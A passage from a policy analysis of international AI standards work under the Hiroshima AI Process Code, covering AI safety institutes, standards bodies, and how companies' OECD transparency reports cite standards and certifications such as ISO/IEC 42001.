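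Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, published guides that September on evaluating AI safety and on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It also worked with NIST to compare the US risk management framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, so that a company using one can find the matching parts of the other. This work has a clearer link to the Code than the American and British documents do, since following the Code is part of the Japanese guidelines for developers of advanced AI. The comparison can show a drafting committee where the two countries already agree, though it is not itself a standard.

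The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By July 2025 its members had run three joint testing exercises, the last on agents, partly to learn how differences in method change the results. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and narrowed its focus to the science of measurement and evaluation, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports.

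The network is the closest match to Fort's Seoul model, and its record partly supports her rating of that model's responsiveness. It published its first guidance in July 2026. That was 20 months after its founding but only about six months after the NIST draft the guidance builds on, a pace SC 42 could hardly have matched.

But the network started with one of the easier subjects. The guidance helps outside evaluators run existing tests that software can score automatically. It excludes red teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it does not provide the kind of safety thresholds that Fort had in mind. The introduction and scope do not mention the Code, although a footnote elsewhere cites the EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose AI. The network's next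 subject is agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The low rating for legitimacy also seems about right. Kenya's membership makes the network slightly broader than the Seoul group, but it does not include China, India or Brazil, which all take part in SC 42.

### Coordination among standards bodies

The work of standards bodies can also overlap. On 11 July 2025, ITU, ISO, IEC and their partners launched the AI Standards Exchange Database, which gives access to more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. Users can search by industry and see documents still in development. At the launch, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that the proliferation of standards often confuses governments and companies, and that the typical development cycle was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs" (Digital Watch, *High-level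 AI Standards panel*, 2025).

The database helps with the confusion but does little about the cycle. A developer can use it to find candidate standards for Action 10, and a committee can check whether someone else has already started on a subject. But the SDOs created it in response to the UN's Global Digital Compact, not the Code, and someone still has to judge the quality of the documents. ITU's report on standards, however, describes the Code's reporting framework in a passage on the need for comparable information about AI systems. It also calls for a faster route from research to standards.

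At the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint statement promising more attention to social effects and human rights, wider participation, and help for countries with less experience of standards work. These commitments could make the process more legitimate, but wider participation does not usually make drafting faster.

### National interests and open consensus

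A government institute answers to its government, and the US centre's mandate is unusually explicit about this. The centre is to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to work with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from the think tank FDD, presented the programme on agents as part of a contest with China. Fort, by contrast, wanted the institutes' experts to disregard national interests when they joined SC 42's working groups.

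Institutes also risk bypassing open consensus. If NIST or the network publishes a method and the main laboratories adopt it, countries outside the group may find the matter settled before SC 42 first votes on it.

NIST responds that zero drafts feed the formal process and do not replace it. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* calls the project "pre-standardization", and NIST expects SDOs to change the texts. The United States would have one vote in SC 42, like every other participating member, so it could not push a draft through alone. This is a good answer for the zero drafts, although whoever writes the first version has a lasting influence on the structure and vocabulary. It is weaker for the guidance that NIST and the network publish directly, since no international ballot follows.

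It is not yet known whether early drafts save time, and Dunietz presents this as something the pilot will show. NIST took 16 months from announcing the project to releasing its first full draft, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes further rounds of comment before an SDO receives the text. Even if the draft then halved the usual three years, the total would still be close to three years. This comparison is slightly unfair to NIST, because ordinary proposals also need preparation before the first vote. Developers can already read and use NIST's draft for free, while ISO charges for most of its finished standards.

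## How do companies' reports cite standards, and what does a citation prove?

Each organisation judges for itself whether it carries out Action 10, so outsiders depend largely on what it chooses to publish. Several leading developers describe their practices through the OECD's reporting framework. Their references to standards range from committee work to certificates. A citation alone proves only that the company made the claim, and the evidence behind such claims varies widely.

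### The reporting framework

The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025 at the G7's request, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Version 1 has 39 questions under seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance
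- research and investment in safety
- human and global interests

Most questions invite free text, with no page limit. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by the Brookings Institution, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports, ranging from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models.

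The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and replaced the questionnaire with version 2.0 in May 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a post of 23 November 2026, explains that the seven themes remain but that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. The OECD also simplified the form for smaller firms, accounted for the growing use of AI agents, and linked the framework to its catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI.

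Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD's *Browse Reports* page lists four more from November. Those reporting in 2026 include Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not published a second report by late November.

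### The questions about standards

Three of the 39 questions in version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mention international technical standards. Question 1g asks whether an organisation helps develop or uses such standards to identify and assess risks. Question 4h asks whether it uses them for risk management and governance policies, and question 5b asks whether it uses them for content provenance.

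Each question refers to "international technical standards or best practices", so a company can truthfully answer yes without using a technical standard. The three questions don't cover which edition of a standard the company follows, which part of the business the standard applies to, or whether anyone outside the company has checked.

The questions also cover Action 10 unevenly. The OECD links five of the seven themes to Action 10 but asks nothing about standards under two of them, information security and transparency reporting, although Action 10 covers both subjects. It asks about helping to develop standards only in question 1g, which is limited to standards on risk, so a company that helps write a provenance standard has no obvious place to mention it.

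### What companies cite

Six reports from 2025 illustrate the range of citations, though they are too few to show how common each kind is. Five of the six organisations have since filed new reports under version 2.0, so their current wording may differ.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was the longest of the first round. In its answer to question 1g, Microsoft describes its work in SC 42 and JTC 21, a European committee writing standards to support the AI Act. It takes part in both through national standards bodies. It also says it uses four ISO/IEC standards on information security, cloud security and software vulnerabilities, and holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification for two products. Microsoft mentions its work on the C2PA provenance specification in the same answer, although the question is about risk.

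Anthropic, a frontier developer, answered the three questions mainly by sending readers to its website. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names no technical standard. For question 4h, the company directs readers to its Trust Center for its "compliance and security certifications" without saying what they are. This doesn't show that Anthropic uses no standards, but readers have to find them outside the report, on pages that the company can change after filing.

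The Canadian telecoms company TELUS answered question 1g with a list of forums. Two of them, a Standards Council of Canada collaborative and a NIST consortium, are clearly connected to standards, but the list also includes research institutes. A stronger claim, absent from that answer, appears under question 3a, on public documentation. There, TELUS's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes an outside evaluation of its AI customer support tool against ISO 31700-1, a standard on privacy by design, and says that the tool is certified.

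Two smaller German firms mention standards in answers to other questions. KYP.ai says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it "adheres to" the risk definitions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is American guidance and not an international standard. Data Privacy and AI, a consultancy with fewer than ten employees, mentions ISO/IEC 42001 when asked how it tests AI systems. It advises clients on the standard but does not claim in that answer to meet it.

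The word "standard" can also refer to a company's own rules. Hitachi's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with "standards of conduct" from the Japanese technology company's own ethical principles. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and TELUS's Model Governance Standard are also internal documents. A keyword search for "standard" would therefore count company rules as technical standards. Searching for "ISO" instead would count a consultancy's list of services as adoption of ISO standards.

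### Sorting the claims

The table sorts the companies' claims by how much an outsider has checked, from least to most.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in standards work | Microsoft works in SC 42 through national bodies | The company helps write standards, whatever its own practice |
| Alignment | KYP.ai adheres to NIST's definitions of risk | The company shares some concepts with the document and may not follow the rest |
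| Self-declared use or conformity | Microsoft uses ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 to handle vulnerabilities | The company says that it follows the standards, perhaps without an outside check |
| Certification | TELUS cites ISO 31700-1 for one tool | An outside body found that something specific met the standard |

This order does not rank how well companies carry out Action 10. Committee work is the most direct evidence that a company helps develop standards, and a certificate is no evidence of that. But committee work shows little about a company's products, and a list of committees doesn't show how much the company's engineers contributed.

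"Use" is the hardest claim to interpret, because it could mean that a company meets every requirement of a standard or that its staff borrowed a few ideas. In its answer to question 1g, Microsoft says that it uses ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It does not mention until question 2g, on security practices, that third parties assess its products and that it has compliance documents for that standard. The second answer makes the first much more informative, but readers have to connect the two themselves.

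The strength of a certification also depends partly on whether the certifier is accredited. Neither TELUS nor Microsoft mentions accreditation when describing its certification in these answers.

### Checking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Microsoft's claim about ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is a good test case because it is fairly specific. The company says that in early 2025 it obtained certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, its AI assistants for office work, and that an independent third party validated its approach.

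A reader who wants to rely on this should start with the certificate. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2026) for Hawk AI, a Munich software firm that has not reported under the Code, is an example for ISO/IEC 27001. It identifies the certifier, limits the scope to a software platform for sanctions screening, anti-money laundering and fraud prevention, and is valid from October 2025 to November 2028. It also refers to version 4.1 of the firm's statement of applicability, which records the controls the firm chose and omitted. The same details matter in a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001.

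Microsoft's answer does not name the certifier. With the name, a reader could check whether an accreditation body has recognised the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. Recognition for a different standard, such as one on factory quality, would not be enough.

The certification came before ISO/IEC 42006, so the auditors had no published AI-specific standard for their own work. A reader should also check that the certificate is still in force, because certifiers can withdraw it before it expires.

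The 2025 claim covers only two products, not Microsoft's whole AI business. IT Brief Australia later reported that Microsoft was certified across products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot, so the scope given in the 2025 report is now out of date.

A certificate like Hawk AI's gives only the version and date of the statement of applicability. A reader would need the statement itself to learn which controls Microsoft left out and why, and Microsoft does not have to publish it.

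**Relevance to the Code.** The certification is relevant mainly to Action 5, which concerns risk management policies. For the most serious risks, Microsoft cites its own Frontier Governance Framework. Under that framework, it assesses whether a model could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, or do expert-level work autonomously. Microsoft does not claim in its answer that the Copilot certification covers this framework.

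After these checks, Microsoft's answer supports only the conclusion that an unnamed outside body found the company had a suitable management system for two office products in early 2025. That would be useful to a business deciding whether to buy Copilot, but not to someone worried about Microsoft's most capable models.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD does not carry out such checks. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers, though they may ask for supporting information that stays private. The page of submitted reports also states that the OECD does not verify their content before publication.

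A report can therefore meet the OECD's requirements even if its claims about standards are vague or wrong. The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge but doesn't have to attach a certificate. Anthropic's short answers, which mostly point to other pages, were enough for publication.

Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the framework appear under the "HAIP Brand", with their names and logos on the OECD's website. The listing shows customers that a company made a commitment and filed a report. It is not an endorsement of the company's practices or a certification that the company complies with the Code.

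The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand's page for failing to report annually, giving information it did not believe to be accurate, or acting inconsistently with its report. This gives companies some reason to be careful. However, OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so they would probably learn about a false claim only if someone else discovered it. The published rules do not explain how an outsider could complain or how the OECD would investigate.

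### What the analyses found

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of 20 reports. The last five of the first round arrived too late to be included. In a press release on the findings, the OECD (2025) said that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly in assessing risks to society. This finding is based on what firms reported, and large firms have more staff to write reports.

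The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* found that consumer-facing companies publish reports on their models and organisation, while firms that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A supplier might therefore show its certificates to customers but leave them out of its public report.

Bogen and colleagues examined the reports more critically, and also drew on interviews and 110 survey responses. They found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies often didn't separate practices already in place from those they were planning or trying out, and rarely gave figures such as error rates. The researchers attribute part of the problem to questions in the form "Does your organization do X?", which attract general answers. All three questions about standards take this form.

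They found that some small developers wrote detailed, audit-style reports citing many standards and frameworks, using the breadth of their compliance to signal maturity beyond their size. Some developers of foundation models, which face intense public scrutiny and have plenty of staff, relied heavily on their own published documents or on links. The number of standards a report cites is therefore a poor measure of how well a company manages risk, since a company with more to prove may cite more of them.

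A more charitable explanation is that small firms without large websites may have nowhere else to describe their practices, and some may meet every standard they cite. Bogen and colleagues studied how companies wrote their reports, so their study cannot show whether the claims were true.

Their survey may not represent the wider AI community, because they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. Brookings discloses both facts, and the study's criticism of large developers' vague answers does not favor the donors.

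### Disclosing audits or ranking reports

To make reports easier to trust, Bogen and colleagues propose that organisations disclose whether anyone independent has audited parts of their submissions, and if so who, when, and what they found. This would be easy to do for standards, because a certificate already contains most of these details. The OECD could ask for the certifier, scope and expiry date whenever a company claims certification. Its staff could then confirm that the certificate exists, which is not much harder than checking that a link works, without having to judge whether the company's AI was safe.

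This would burden small companies because audits are expensive. A careful firm that could not afford one might look worse than a careless firm with a certificate for a minor product. Publishing the scope of each audit would reduce that problem but not remove it.

Ranking reports has met more resistance. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations and held a stakeholder meeting in June 2025. According to Bogen and colleagues, the researchers recorded objections to their own proposal for ranking or scoring reports. Some of the resistance may come from companies that don't want comparisons to expose their weaknesses. But it is also fair to object that a single score would compare documents that companies wrote for different readers. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, a summary of the interviews, identifies five audiences for the reports,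 including international bodies and policy stakeholders. If the score also gave points for each standard cited, it would reward the habit that Bogen and colleagues noticed among small firms.

Readers can use the tick-boxes in version 2.0 to compare organisations without ranking them. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a post of 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations studied build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessments that extend beyond the model to the tools, data and systems an agent can reach.

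These figures show where detailed practice becomes less common, but they are based on what organisations report about themselves. A count of standards would have the same limit, and if one tick could mean either an accredited certificate or loose alignment, the total would also be a poor measure of how many organisations meet a standard.

### Using the same evidence under EU rules

An organisation can use some of the same documents under several sets of rules, which reduces the work of reporting. In June 2026, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the questions in version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements, and that 58% of these align strongly or partly (Ségerie and Salter, *Bridging frameworks*, OECD, September 2026). That is about 46% of all the questions.

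Ségerie and Salter conclude that companies can reuse evidence they prepare for EU rules when they report under the Code. For example, a developer that has already documented its risk assessments for a European regulator could use that documentation in its report. Documents from an ISO/IEC 42001 management system could probably save work too, although CeSIA compared the reporting questions with EU rules, not technical standards.

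Despite the overlap, a report under the Code does not prove compliance with EU law. The OECD states that taking part in its framework does not amount to compliance with any other. The reports are also public, and the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential information, so a regulator might see the full risk assessment while readers of the public report see only a summary.
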